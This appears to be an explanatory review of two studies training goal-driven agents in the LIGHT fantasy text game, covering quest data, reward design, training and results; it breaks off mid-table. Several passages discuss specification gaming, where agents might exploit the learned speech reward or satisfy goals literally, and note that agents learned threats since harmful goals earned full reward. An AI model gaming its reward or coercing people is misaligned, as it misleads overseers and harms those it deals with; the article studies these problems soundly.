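# Goal-Driven Agents in the LIGHT Fantasy Text Game: Two Studies by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and Colleagues

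## What is LIGHT, and why train agents to pursue goals in it?

LIGHT (Learning in Interactive Games with Humans and Text) is a text adventure game set in a medieval fantasy world. Facebook AI Research, the artificial intelligence lab of the company now called Meta, released it in 2019 for the study of software agents that both talk and act. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, later led two studies that trained agents to pursue a character's goals in the game. The papers appeared at computational linguistics conferences in 2021 and 2022, each after a preprint the year before.

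In both studies the goal is a quest, which pairs a written motivation with a game action that fulfils it. *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dragon who meets a knight at the edge of a cliff. The dragon likes to hoard treasure, and the knight is carrying a golden dragon egg. The dragon's motivation is to recover the stolen egg and punish the knight, and the goal action is "hit knight". The dragon's plan also includes taking back the egg ten minutes before hitting the knight, but that is not the goal action.

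One person who played this quest reached its goal mostly by talking. They accused the knight, whose lines came from a computer model, of theft and demanded an amusing story before the burning began. The player picked up the egg during the conversation and struck only after the knight made a threat. The two studies aimed to teach an agent to mix speech and action in this way.

### A game without goals

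Urbanek, Fan and colleagues had crowdworkers write almost everything in LIGHT, as they describe in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019). The researchers supplied 37 categories of place, such as graveyard or bazaar. The workers wrote a description and a backstory for each location and named the characters and objects that belonged there. They also wrote a persona for each character, a self-description of three to five sentences, and noted how each object can be used, for example as food or as a weapon. LIGHT has 663 locations, 3,462 objects and, according to both of Ammanabrolu's papers, 1,775 characters. The 2019 paper and the project's web page, ParlAI's *LIGHT*, list 1,755, so the higher number may be a copying error.

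Players read a text description of their surroundings and can respond with free-form speech or with actions, which follow templates built on 13 kinds of verb, such as "get", "give", "steal" and "wear". *I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the game engine as a graph. Each location, object and character is a node, and labelled links record facts such as which object is inside which. Most actions change these links, and every action has conditions. A character must be in the same room as an object's owner to steal it, and can eat only food it is carrying. Hitting or hugging another character requires only a shared room, and the only effect is that the other character is notified. The engine would therefore have accepted the dragon's goal action on the first move.

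Urbanek and colleagues then placed pairs of crowdworkers in a location, gave each a character, and recorded 10,777 episodes in which the two took turns speaking and acting. The players only had to play their characters convincingly. They were given no goals, though some invented their own. A model can learn from these records how a servant addresses a king, but not whether the servant got what he wanted, because the records don't include his goal.

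### Who carried out the two studies

LIGHT came from Facebook, but only the 2021 study was a joint project with the company. Ammanabrolu was at Georgia Tech, and his five co-authors, Jack Urbanek, Margaret Li, Arthur Szlam, Tim Rocktäschel and Jason Weston, were at Facebook AI Research. All the co-authors except Li had also worked on the original LIGHT paper.

Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl wrote the later study, *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021), without a Facebook co-author. All three list Georgia Tech as their affiliation, and Ammanabrolu also lists the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. They reused LIGHT and the quests from the earlier study, and built software that generates more worlds and quests for training.

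Both papers fit the plan of Ammanabrolu's dissertation, which Mark Riedl supervised, with Weston on the committee. The abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu* (2021) divides the research into operating in text adventures and creating them, and proposes combining the two so that agents learn language better and can handle more situations.

### Learning language by interaction

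In *Situated language learning via interactive narratives*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2021) explain why agents should learn to pursue goals in a game. What people say depends on their situation, and why they say it draws on common sense gained through experience. Ammanabrolu and Riedl therefore hypothesise that an agent needs both interactivity and grounding to use language in service of a goal. Interactivity lets the agent act and observe the result, and grounding in an environment connects words to things and events in a world.

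Most of the material researchers used to train language systems offered neither. A static dataset is a fixed collection of text, so nothing the learner says changes what comes next. Ammanabrolu and Riedl name this as one possible reason why agents that communicate in pursuit of a goal were still primitive. Ammanabrolu had also called such agents "still quite primitive" in a 2020 interview with the website TechXplore, which Science Times (2020) reported.

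Text games give an agent a world to interact with, without the difficulties of vision and physical movement. They are still hard because the player never sees the full state of the world and must reason from partial descriptions. LIGHT adds characters who respond to speech. An agent that wants a pirate's treasure can steal it or persuade the pirate to hand it over, so it has to learn when to speak and when to act.

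Others held this view before Ammanabrolu. *Mastering the Dungeon* (2018), a Facebook paper that also used a fantasy text game, contrasted static datasets with the way humans learn language. Urbanek and colleagues built LIGHT on the hypothesis that agents placed in a rich but manageable world would learn to use language more easily than agents trained only on large bodies of text.

Ammanabrolu's view has changed little since. He became an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego in 2024, as UC San Diego's *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE* (2024) reports, and leads the PEARLS Lab there. The lab's research page, *Teach agents to operate in complex text-based simulations*, repeats the 2021 hypothesis almost word for word. The aim has widened somewhat to include collaboration with people. The lab's mission statement describes an agent that learns to carry out a task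 from human feedback as well as from its surroundings.

Evidence from human learners makes the hypothesis plausible but can't settle it for machines, which can take in far more text than a person could read. A fair test would train the same kind of agent with and without interaction, and the 2021 study includes such a comparison.

### The first agents with goals in LIGHT

Prabhumoye and colleagues had already given LIGHT agents goals about eight months before the dragon paper appeared as a preprint. Li, Urbanek, Szlam and Weston worked on both papers. Explaining the earlier method also introduces most of the machine-learning terms used in the later studies.

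The researchers took a recorded episode between two humans and randomly chose one character's action as the goal. The agent played the other character. It could only speak, and it had either one turn or three to get its partner to perform the action. In one successful episode the agent, as a guard, told an archer that the king kept the best weapons in this armoury and invited him to look. The archer picked up a weapon, which was the goal.

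The agent learned this by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. After the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. Here the reward was 1 if the partner performed the goal action and 0 otherwise. An agent's rule for choosing its next move in a given situation is called its policy, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects more reward.

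In behavioural cloning, a model learns from records to copy what humans did in each situation, without trial and error. Prabhumoye and colleagues trained the partner this way and then kept it fixed. If both sides had kept learning together, they might have developed a private code that used English words without their English meanings.

All the models in the study were pre-trained on 174 million examples of conversation from Reddit. Pre-training means training a model on other, usually much larger data before the task itself. The models were also retrieval models, which pick a sentence from a list instead of writing one. The list held about 111,000 utterances from the LIGHT recordings, so the agent could only say things that crowdworkers had already said.

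In locations seen in training, the best agent got its partner to perform the desired game action within three turns in 56.1 percent of episodes, compared with 41.4 percent for a model that had only imitated humans. These figures are less impressive given that an agent that uttered random sentences succeeded 34.9 percent of the time. The partner often performed the action anyway, which is not surprising, since a human in the same scene had performed it too.

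Success also depended heavily on the action. The best agent got the hug it wanted 85 percent of the time, but it got an object put somewhere only 4 percent of the time. Some goals could not be achieved in one turn by any choice open to the agent, and having three turns raised its success rate on these only to about 7 percent. The agent had learned to choose a good prompt for an action that was already likely, but it showed little sign of being able to build up an argument over several turns.

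Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe the goals in this work as artificially selected. That is a little harsh, because each goal came from something a person had chosen to do in that setting. But the agent had no motive for its requests. It also could not act for itself, so it never had to choose between stealing the treasure and asking for it.

### How crowdworkers made the quests

Ammanabrolu and colleagues built the LIGHT-Quests dataset for the 2021 study to supply the missing reasons for characters' actions. In the first phase, crowdworkers earned $2.75 for a task that took about ten minutes. They saw a character, a setting and an action the character was about to take, and explained the action at three levels. The short motivation was something the character could satisfy within ten minutes. The mid motivation was hours or days ahead, and the long one weeks or months. In the example the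 researchers showed them, a farmer gets a shovel to dig a hole (short), plant potatoes that day (mid) and prepare for a potato festival (long).

The workers then filled in a timeline of seven actions, with the given action at "now", three before it and three after. They chose each verb from a menu but could type in the objects and characters, so a timeline may contain steps that the engine would reject. For example, the dragon's plan includes "eat the knight", which the engine would reject because a knight is not food.

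The appendix shows that the workers started with an action and then came up with reasons for it, though the main text could easily suggest that they invented a goal first and then worked out the steps towards it. This probably explains why the dragon's motivation fits its goal so oddly. A worker who had to justify "hit knight" thought of a stolen egg and then mentioned the egg first in the sentence. An agent that reads the motivation has to work out that hitting the knight is what achieves the goal.

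In the second phase, people played the quests. Each player received a character, a setting and one of the motivations, while a fixed model, the partner agent, played the other character. A learned model called the Dungeon Master scored how likely the player's utterances were in context, from 1 to 5, and players could perform actions only after they had collected enough points. Actions that matched the quest's timeline earned more points. The game ended after at most six turns of dialogue on each side.

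The researchers added the points to encourage role-play and improve the data. But according to the appendix, the same ranking model both played the partner and scored the player. The model had been trained on earlier LIGHT dialogue and in practice counted a line as in character if it rated the line as likely, so players who wanted points had reason to imitate that dialogue.

After filtering, the researchers divided the material as follows:

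| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quests | 5,982 | 756 | 748 | 7,486 |
| Human demonstrations | 1,800 | 100 | 211 | 2,111 |

The test quests are for zero-shot evaluation, in which an agent attempts quests it did not train on. They are less novel than the term can suggest, since they come from the same game and were collected in the same way as the training quests.

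An average demonstration contains 10.74 utterances and 2.18 actions. Each player was limited to six turns, so the first figure must count both speakers, and a typical player spoke five or six times. There were about five utterances for every action, partly because players had to talk before they could act. The agent takes its own balance between speaking and acting from these demonstrations.

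## How does the agent decide what to say and do?

In one transcript that Ammanabrolu and colleagues published in 2021, a trained agent plays a witch in a prison tower and its partner agent plays a fairy. The witch's motivation is to get a dirty wooden bucket to make a potion. After rambling talk about a missing princess, the witch demands the bucket "or I'll feed you to my cat", and the fairy gives it to her. This last exchange involves every part of the system.

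### One turn, step by step

The agent's input is one long text containing the setting, the witch's persona and motivation, and everything the two characters have said and done so far. The encoder, a transformer (the kind of neural network that underlies modern language models), turns this text into numbers. For the agents with pre-training, the researchers froze an encoder with 12 layers and 256 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) and put three new layers on top. Only the new layers change during reinforcement learning, because adjusting the whole encoder by trial and error would have taken too much data and computing power. The Scratch agent's encoder has only three layers.

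The switch then determines whether the witch speaks or acts, and so which of two smaller networks is used. The action network gives a probability to each of 4,710 actions, and the dialogue network gives one to each of 22,672 utterances, so the agent never composes its own sentences. During training, it picks from these options at random according to their probabilities.

In this turn the switch selects speech, and the dialogue network picks the threat. The partner agent reads the conversation and responds, here with an action. The game engine moves the bucket from the fairy to the witch and checks whether this completes the quest. The Dungeon Master scores how natural the threat was. In training, the agent would then receive its rewards, and the next turn would begin with this exchange added to the history.

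Choosing from a list makes the agent's task much easier by limiting it to fewer than 30,000 options. In *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020) worked on the text adventure *Zork*, whose 697-word vocabulary allows about 160 trillion five-word commands. Their agent filled in templates instead, which still left more than 100 million possibilities.

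Both lists come from the human demonstrations, apparently from all of them. The 2,111 demonstrations average 10.74 utterances each, which makes 22,672. (The same calculation for actions gives about 4,600, slightly fewer than the 4,710 in the paper.) The list of utterances therefore seems to include lines from the 211 test demonstrations, as well as lines that the partner model generated. The witch's threat mentions the prison tower, the bucket and her cat, so it very probably comes from a demonstration of this same test quest. The agent had a suitable line on its list even though it had not trained on the quest.

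### When the agent speaks and when it acts

The agent learns which line or action to choose, but it does not really learn when to speak and when to act. Instead, it performs one action after every k utterances. During training, k matches the ratio of utterances to actions in the human demonstration of that quest, while during testing it matches the average ratio, about 4.9 utterances per action.

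Ammanabrolu and colleagues call this a learned switch in the 2021 appendix and a "meta policy" trained to mimic how often people act or talk in the 2022 paper. The ratio comes from human data, but the rule doesn't depend on what is happening in the game. For example, if the knight threatens the dragon when the dragon has spoken only twice since its last action, the dragon has to keep talking.

The researchers compared this rule with a fixed rule that produces an action every three steps in every quest. They tested both on the 211 test demonstrations and averaged the results over three runs. The figures are the percentages of quests in which the agent reached the act goal, the speech goal, or both in the same episode.

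| Agent | Switch | Act goal | Speech goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | Ratio from human play | 0.418 | 0.118 | 0.103 |
| Scratch | Action every 3 steps | 0.295 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Adaptive | Ratio from human play | 0.420 | 0.330 | 0.303 |
| Adaptive | Action every 3 steps | 0.274 | 0.294 | 0.236 |

The human ratio clearly worked better, but the comparison can't show why, because that ratio both varies from quest to quest during training and leaves more room for speech. Testing a fixed rule of one action after every five utterances would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not report such a test. The drop in act goals is surprising, since an agent that acts every three steps has more chances to complete the quest itself.

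The published transcripts only partly fit the rule. An agent playing a mermaid hunter acts, speaks five times and acts again, which fits the rule. But an agent playing a sheriff acts on four of its seven turns. The paper doesn't explain this, and the switch in the code may have been more flexible than the one the paper describes.

### What earns a reward

Achieving the act goal earns a reward of 1. The game engine checks the actions of both characters, so the witch earns the same reward for taking the bucket herself as for getting the fairy to hand it over.

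The speech reward has two parts, each giving the agent 1/(2n), where n is the number of utterances in the human demonstration of the quest. The agent receives the first if its line appears in the demonstration, but only once per episode for each line. It also receives the second each time the Dungeon Master ranks its line among the "top-k" most likely lines in the context. The researchers do not give the value of this k, which is unrelated to the k of the switch.

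Suppose the demonstration has five utterances, so that each part is worth 0.1. A line that is in the demonstration and ranks highly earns 0.2. Repeating that line earns only 0.1, provided it still ranks highly. An agent that says all five lines from the demonstration, each when the Dungeon Master ranks it highly, earns 1.0. This equals the reward for the act goal, probably by design.

The first part of the reward doesn't depend on the order of the lines, so the dragon could open with the human player's parting words and still earn it. Only the second part depends on whether a line fits its place in the conversation.

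The researchers do not mention a limit on the second part. If there was none, an agent could earn far more from likely remarks than from completing its quest. Their settings list 100 steps per episode. With one action after every five utterances, that allows about 83 utterances, which could earn more than 8 points at 0.1 each. Exploiting a reward this way is called specification gaming. The researchers do not report whether their agents did this with the speech reward.

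They also do not say how much speech reward an agent needs before a speech goal counts as achieved. The Adaptive agent reached the speech goal in 33 percent of test quests, but it may have said one suitable line or several in each of those quests.

The 2021 paper also does not specify which quests the agent trained on. Both k and the first part of the speech reward require a demonstration, but the training set has less than a third as many demonstrations as quests, so most training quests cannot have one. The agent may have trained only on quests that had one. The 2022 paper says that all the original quests have demonstrations, which does not match these counts. For the software-generated quests added in the 2022 study, Ammanabrolu and colleagues used only the Dungeon Master's ranking as the speech reward.

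### How rewards change the agent

The LIGHT agent is trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method. In A2C, an actor network chooses moves, and a critic network predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation onwards. The LIGHT agent has two actors, the action network and the dialogue network, which share one critic.

After each move, the training program compares the result with the critic's prediction. The difference is called the advantage:

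advantage = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the turn, and V(now) and V(next) are the critic's predictions before and after the move. The discount γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. A positive advantage makes the chosen move more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The program also adjusts the critic to make its predictions more accurate.

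The witch's threat shows how speech can earn the reward for an action. The numbers here are invented. Before the threat, the critic predicts a future reward of 0.4. The fairy hands over the bucket, which earns 1, and the Dungeon Master ranks the threat highly, which earns another 0.1. If the episode ends there, V(next) is 0 and the advantage is 1.1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.7. The threat then becomes considerably more likely in similar situations.

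If the fairy refuses and the critic now predicts 0.3, the advantage is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.4, or about zero. A line can also have a positive advantage without any immediate reward. If a friendly question raises the critic's prediction from 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4, or about 0.19. In principle, the agent can therefore learn to say things that make success more likely several turns later. This depends on the critic learning to predict a higher value when the fairy is friendly, and so more likely to give up her bucket. Sharing a single critic helps because it learns from both speech and actions.

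Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained 32 copies of the agent in parallel, each for a million interactions with the game. Each copy in a batch started with a different quest. They chose the quests by priority sampling, which gives a quest a higher chance of selection if the agent has completed it less often. Without it, the agent would spend much of its training on quests it could already complete.

Even with fixed lists, most options make no sense at a given moment. For example, the witch can't give away a sword she doesn't have. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that favours valid outputs. Valid actions are those the engine would accept, and valid utterances are those the Dungeon Master rates most likely. The Dungeon Master thus influences the agent's speech through both the reward and this term. According to the researchers, preliminary experiments suggested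 that the extra terms cut the number of training steps needed by "a couple orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundredfold.

The formula for this term is probably misprinted. Cross-entropy is the usual way to train a network to separate valid from invalid options. For an option with probability π, where y is 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, training normally increases

y log π + (1 − y) log(1 − π)

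but the 2021 paper has

y log π + (1 − y)(1 − log π)

The two formulas agree for valid options. For an invalid option with a probability of 1 percent, the usual formula gives about −0.01 and the printed one about 5.6. As the probability falls further, the usual value approaches 0, and the pressure to lower the probability stays modest. The printed value grows without limit, so training would push harder and harder against options that the agent had already almost ruled out. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht printed the same expression a year earlier and called it cross-entropy. It seems more likely to be an error copied from one paper to the next than a deliberate change, and the code may well have used the standard form.

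### Why the partner does not learn

The partner agent learned from Reddit conversations, the original LIGHT dialogues and the quest demonstrations. It has no motivation of its own, but it learned to respond to characters who have one. Like Prabhumoye and colleagues, the researchers then kept the partner fixed to prevent language drift, in which the agents' English loses its ordinary meaning.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured how severe this can be. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The researchers then trained the two together, rewarding the first only for how well the second produced the right German. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The models got better at communicating, and the German score rose from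 16.30 to 24.51, but the intermediate text became less like English, and its score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

Lee and colleagues recovered much of the lost English by also rewarding sentences to which a language model gave a high probability. The score rose to 21.63 with one such model, and to 23.65 when they added a reward for matching a picture of the scene. They argued that a language model can keep an agent's sentences fluent even when they no longer mean what they appear to mean.

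The LIGHT agent can't invent words, and the fixed partner keeps it from giving familiar sentences new meanings. But the agent can still learn the partner's quirks. If the partner tends to hand over any object another character demands, the agent will learn to make demands, whether or not a person would give in.

### Harmful goals earn the full reward

The reward doesn't depend on whether a goal is harmful. The mermaid hunter's motivation is to hit a fish seller "to remind them who I am", and doing so earns the same reward of 1 as hugging a sad butler. Likewise, if a threat and a polite request both get the agent the bucket, their rewards differ only because of the demonstration and the Dungeon Master's ranking.

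Ammanabrolu and colleagues knew that their agent might use language that is acceptable from a fictional character but not in the real world. As a safeguard, they had the agent retrieve existing utterances, so that developers could remove unsuitable ones in advance. They said that this reduced the problem without eliminating it, and they used the same safeguard in the 2022 study. It does not cover actions such as hitting, and a line that is harmless in one scene can be a threat in another. The researchers did not report which lines they removed, if any, and the threat to feed the fairy to a cat was still available to the agent.

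*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed harmful actions directly, in other text games and without dialogue. The study used Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures with labels for harmful and helpful behaviour. In *Zork*, for example, a player earns points for breaking into a house and stealing things. The researchers' agent, GALAD, avoids such behaviour by changing which actions it considers.

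GALAD relies on Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday behaviour. Delphi was too large to run at every step of a game, so the researchers used it to train a model about a hundredth of its size that suggests possible actions. They trained this smaller model on records of people and programs playing other games, and gave each example less weight the higher Delphi's estimate of the probability that it was bad. An action with a 90 percent probability of being bad had a tenth of the normal weight. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train GALAD to choose among the suggestions.

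The abstract reports 25 percent less harmful behaviour than the best earlier method and 4 percent better task performance. The 25 percent matches the drop in harm relative to progress in the game, from 0.44 to 0.33. The average harm score fell less, by about 15 percent, from 1.48 to 1.26. Task performance rose from 3.62 to 3.76 percent of the maximum score, so none of the agents got far in these games.

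The alternatives' performance may be the more useful finding for LIGHT. When the researchers also subtracted a penalty for bad behaviour from GALAD's reward, its harm score rose to 1.53 and its completion rate fell to 2.45 percent. They concluded that it is easier to teach an agent beforehand what not to do than to make it balance two objectives during training. Like the retrieval safeguard, GALAD's method limits the agent's options, but it takes the situation into account.

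Deciding what counts as harmful was also difficult. Crowdworkers who saw 210 scenes in context agreed with the benchmark's labels of good or bad only 67 percent of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues warned that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data lean heavily towards Western norms.

Later work has often used MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of interactive stories in which the player chooses from a menu of actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a way to adjust agents' choices at test time. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cut violations from 30.0 to 8.2 percent in one of the benchmark's games while keeping 76 percent of the reward.

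An agent can also be too well behaved for a fantasy game, which needs convincing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that language models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and linked this to safety training. A LIGHT agent built on such a model might never threaten the fairy, but it might also play a dragon unconvincingly.

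## What did the 2021 experiments show about pre-training and persuasion?

In the main experiments of the 2021 study, Ammanabrolu and colleagues first compared agents whose encoders had different pre-training, and then took away an agent's ability to speak or to act. The best pre-training made the agent much better at dialogue but hardly changed how often it completed its quests. Agents that could only talk rarely got their partner to complete a quest for them.

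### The five encoders

Some of the pre-training used ATOMIC-LIGHT, a set of everyday if-then facts that the researchers rewrote for a fantasy world. The original set, ATOMIC, describes what an unnamed "PersonX" needs, wants or intends when doing something, and what happens as a result. The researchers blanked out the nouns and had BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, replace them with words from LIGHT. One new fact is that a citizen who kills animals for food first needs to learn to hunt. Others make less sense, such as one about an undead warrior who hardens a pharaoh's mind.

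The five encoders differ in what they learned from before reinforcement learning began:

| Encoder | Pre-training |
|---|---|
| Scratch | None |
| General | Reddit conversations and ATOMIC-LIGHT |
| Light | The original LIGHT recordings and LIGHT-Quests |
| General+Light | All of this data together |
| Adaptive | The General data first, then all of the data together |

The researchers trained the encoder on the LIGHT recordings and the quest demonstrations to predict what a player would say or do next. They also used the quests to train it to predict the actions in the timelines that crowdworkers had written.

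### Better dialogue, but no more completed quests

The test was the same as for the switch. The agent attempted each of the 211 test quests once in each of three runs. The table again shows the share of quests in which the agent reached each goal. The last row is for agents that had the same encoders but learned by behavioural cloning. The researchers reported only the combined figure for these agents.

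| Goal | Scratch | General | Light | General+Light | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act goal | 0.418 | 0.146 | 0.115 | 0.251 | 0.420 |
| Speech goal | 0.118 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.081 | 0.303 |
| Both, behavioural cloning | 0.0003 | 0.00226 | 0.0934 | 0.115 | 0.147 |

Adaptive had the best score in every row, but it beat Scratch on act goals by only about one episode in 633. Its advantage was mainly in dialogue, where it reached the speech goal nearly three times as often as Scratch. As a result, it achieved both goals in about 64 of the 211 quests, compared with 22 for Scratch.

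The other three pre-trained encoders did worse than no pre-training. Light did worst, although its data came from the game. Under behavioural cloning, the order was more predictable. Scratch did worst, and each addition of relevant data improved the result. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that pre-training for reinforcement learning needs a careful balance of general and specific tasks.

The order of the tasks also seems to matter, because General+Light and Adaptive learned from the same data but performed differently. The researchers thought that starting with the general data helped Adaptive balance the two kinds of task. But Adaptive may also have had more training. The researchers ended pre-training when an encoder's accuracy stopped improving or after 24 hours, and Adaptive went through this twice. They did not report a General+Light encoder trained for the same total time as Adaptive.

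A separate test in the appendix may explain why Adaptive completed no more quests than Scratch. The researchers had models predict the next action in a quest's timeline from 100 candidates, without reinforcement learning. Adaptive chose correctly 41.7 percent of the time and Scratch 23.3 percent. For the action at "now", however, Scratch did better, with 40.1 percent to Adaptive's 34.2. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, since the "now" action is the easiest to guess from the short motivation. But that action also completes the quest, so Scratch was good at the prediction that an act goal requires.

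The same test showed that the models used the motivations. Without them, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, averaged over Scratch and Adaptive. It fell by about 7 points on an easier task, where any action from the timeline counted as correct. The researchers did not report a similar check for the agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Did interaction beat imitation?

In Ammanabrolu and colleagues' table, reinforcement learning gave better results than behavioural cloning only for Scratch, General and Adaptive, although they wrote that this was true "for all the models". With the Light encoder, the cloned agent achieved both goals more than four times as often as the agent trained by reinforcement learning (0.0934 against 0.022). The cloned agent also did better with General+Light (0.115 against 0.081).

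Two of the cloning figures are also hard to explain. Three runs of 211 quests make 633 episodes, so the lowest possible score above zero is about 0.0016. Scratch's 0.0003 is below that, and General's 0.00226 would mean 1.4 successful episodes. The researchers may have calculated these figures differently, or they may be misprints, but both scores are close to zero either way.

The claim does hold for the best agent of each type. Adaptive achieved both goals in 30.3 percent of quests after reinforcement learning and in 14.7 percent after cloning. This is the study's best evidence for the hypothesis that agents learn language better through interaction. But the comparison favours reinforcement learning, because agents trained that way practised for 32 million interactions and were rewarded for the same two goals that the test measured, while the cloned agents only learned to copy people. The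 result shows that practising a task with feedback can help a lot, but not that the agent understands language better.

In the 2022 paper, Ammanabrolu and colleagues cited the 2021 study as evidence that interactive learning can be "significantly more sample efficient" than supervised learning, meaning it needs less training data. The 2021 experiments did not really test this, because they showed how many reinforcement learning steps different agents needed but did not compare those amounts with the data needed for cloning.

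### Did the agents exploit the rewards?

The researchers suggested that specification gaming might partly explain why Scratch did better than most of the pre-trained agents. They cited *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

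Ammanabrolu and colleagues did not say what the equivalent would be in LIGHT. Scratch may have learned to turn a motivation such as "I will hit the fish seller" straight into the matching action, making little use of the conversation. This would fit its high score for act goals and low score for speech goals. But Scratch also reached more speech goals than General, Light and General+Light, so a shortcut for actions can't be the whole explanation.

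The game's criterion for success can be very literal. In one published transcript, the Adaptive agent plays a queen who wants to get to a large stone fireplace, and she completes her quest with the action "get large stone fireplace", which means picking it up. The problem is probably with the quest rather than the agent, since a crowdworker had to invent a reason for an action that made little sense.

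An agent that exploited the speech reward would be harder to spot. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a learned reward model can be wrong, and the Dungeon Master is such a model. It rewarded the agents' lines in training and scored them in the test, so an agent that had learned to exploit its errors would have done well in both.

Adaptive's high speech score could therefore mean that its dialogue was better, or that it more closely matched the kind of dialogue the Dungeon Master rewarded. Adaptive's encoder and the Dungeon Master were both trained on LIGHT conversations and quest demonstrations. This shared training data can't fully explain the score, because the Light encoder was trained on it too and reached the speech goal in only 2.8 percent of quests. Human ratings would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not report any.

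### Persuading the partner

In the second experiment, the researchers trained some agents that could only act and others that could only speak. The speech-only agents had to get their partners to complete the quest. Some of these speech-only agents received no speech reward and learned only from whether the quest succeeded.

| Agent | Training | Act goal | Speech goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
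| Scratch | Acting and speaking | 0.418 | 0.118 | 0.103 |
| Scratch | Acting only | 0.478 | – | – |
| Scratch | Speaking only | 0.036 | 0.165 | 0.028 |
| Scratch | Speaking only, no speech reward | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Adaptive | Acting and speaking | 0.420 | 0.330 | 0.303 |
| Adaptive | Acting only | 0.469 | – | – |
| Adaptive | Speaking only | 0.040 | 0.341 | 0.030 |
| Adaptive | Speaking only, no speech reward | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.041 |

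Agents that could only act completed nearly half of their quests, while those that could only speak completed about 4 percent. The researchers concluded that doing something yourself is much easier than persuading someone else to do it. The results clearly support this for the agents and partner they tested.

Even the 4 percent may overstate how persuasive the agents were, because the partner sometimes takes the intended action by chance. The 2021 study has no baseline with random utterances to measure how often this happens. In an earlier study by Prabhumoye and colleagues, an agent that uttered random sentences succeeded in about a third of episodes, though the goals in that study were actions a person had performed in the same scene.

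The agents persuaded their partner more often without the speech reward. Ammanabrolu and colleagues inferred that the lines needed to persuade the partner probably often differ from those that earn the most speech reward. For example, a dragon who wants an egg might do best to keep demanding it, even though no human player would talk that way.

The evidence for this conflict is weak. In a typical run, the number of quests completed by speech alone rose from about 8 to 11 for Scratch and from about 8 to 14 for Adaptive. The last column of the table is also evidence against a conflict. When Adaptive could only speak and its partner completed the quest, Adaptive had also reached the speech goal about 75 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent across all episodes. For Scratch, the figures were 78 and 17 percent. Speech was therefore more natural than usual in episodes where persuasion succeeded,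 at least by the Dungeon Master's scores. Both goals may have been easier to reach in some quests than in others.

The two rewards could still have interfered with each other during training, even if the same line can earn both. An agent can earn a little speech reward on almost any turn, but it rarely earns anything by persuading its partner. Training therefore mostly reinforces lines that sound likely, whether or not they help with the quest. When the researchers removed the speech reward, the agent could learn only from success in the quest.

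The witch's conversation with the fairy fits this explanation. She doesn't ask for the bucket in her first three lines. Her threat then sounds natural enough in a prison tower and gets her what she wants. In another transcript, a military commander who needs sand for a planning exercise asks "Where's the sand?" and his partner gives him some. The researchers chose these examples from episodes in which the agent reached both goals, so the examples show that one line can serve both goals but not how often this happens.

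A single demand or question was enough, so neither character had to argue a case. AI systems have since become far more persuasive with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems beat world championship debaters at persuasion and raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

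### How good were the agents in absolute terms?

The comparisons between encoders are more reliable than the scores, because the agents' list of utterances appears to include lines from the test demonstrations. If those demonstrations are of average length, they would account for about 2,270 of the 22,672 lines, or one in ten.

This matters most for speech goals, because half of the speech reward depends on saying a line from the demonstration of that quest. If the list had contained only lines from training quests, an agent could have earned this half only where a test line happened to match one of them. All the agents had the same list, so it doesn't explain Adaptive's lead over Scratch. But it means the 33 percent doesn't measure how well the agent would talk in a scene for which nobody had written suitable lines.

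The researchers also compared the agents with people, who reached the act goal in 60 percent of quests when the demonstrations were collected. Adaptive's 42 percent is about 70 percent of that rate. However, people had at most six turns of dialogue and had to talk before they could act, while the agents' training episodes could last 100 steps. The paper does not give a different limit for the test.

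The extra time may not have helped much. In each of the six successful episodes the researchers published, the agent took at most about seven turns. But it's unclear how many of the agents' other successes came after a human player would have run out of time.

### Combining demonstrations with practice

The 2021 study trained agents with either behavioural cloning or reinforcement learning. Demonstrations helped train some of the encoders, but the networks that chose the agent's lines and actions were untrained when reinforcement learning began. Researchers now often train a language model on demonstrations first and then use reinforcement learning.

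Ammanabrolu's PEARLS Lab studied this combination in 2025 with TextWorld, a program that generates text-game puzzles. The lab used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and took its demonstrations from TextWorld's own solutions. It assumed a demonstration costs ten times as much as a practice game and compared several ways of spending the same budget. The lab trained the model on simple games, then tested it on both simple games and harder ones with larger worlds and longer solutions.

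| Demonstrations | Practice games | Success, simple games | Success, harder games |
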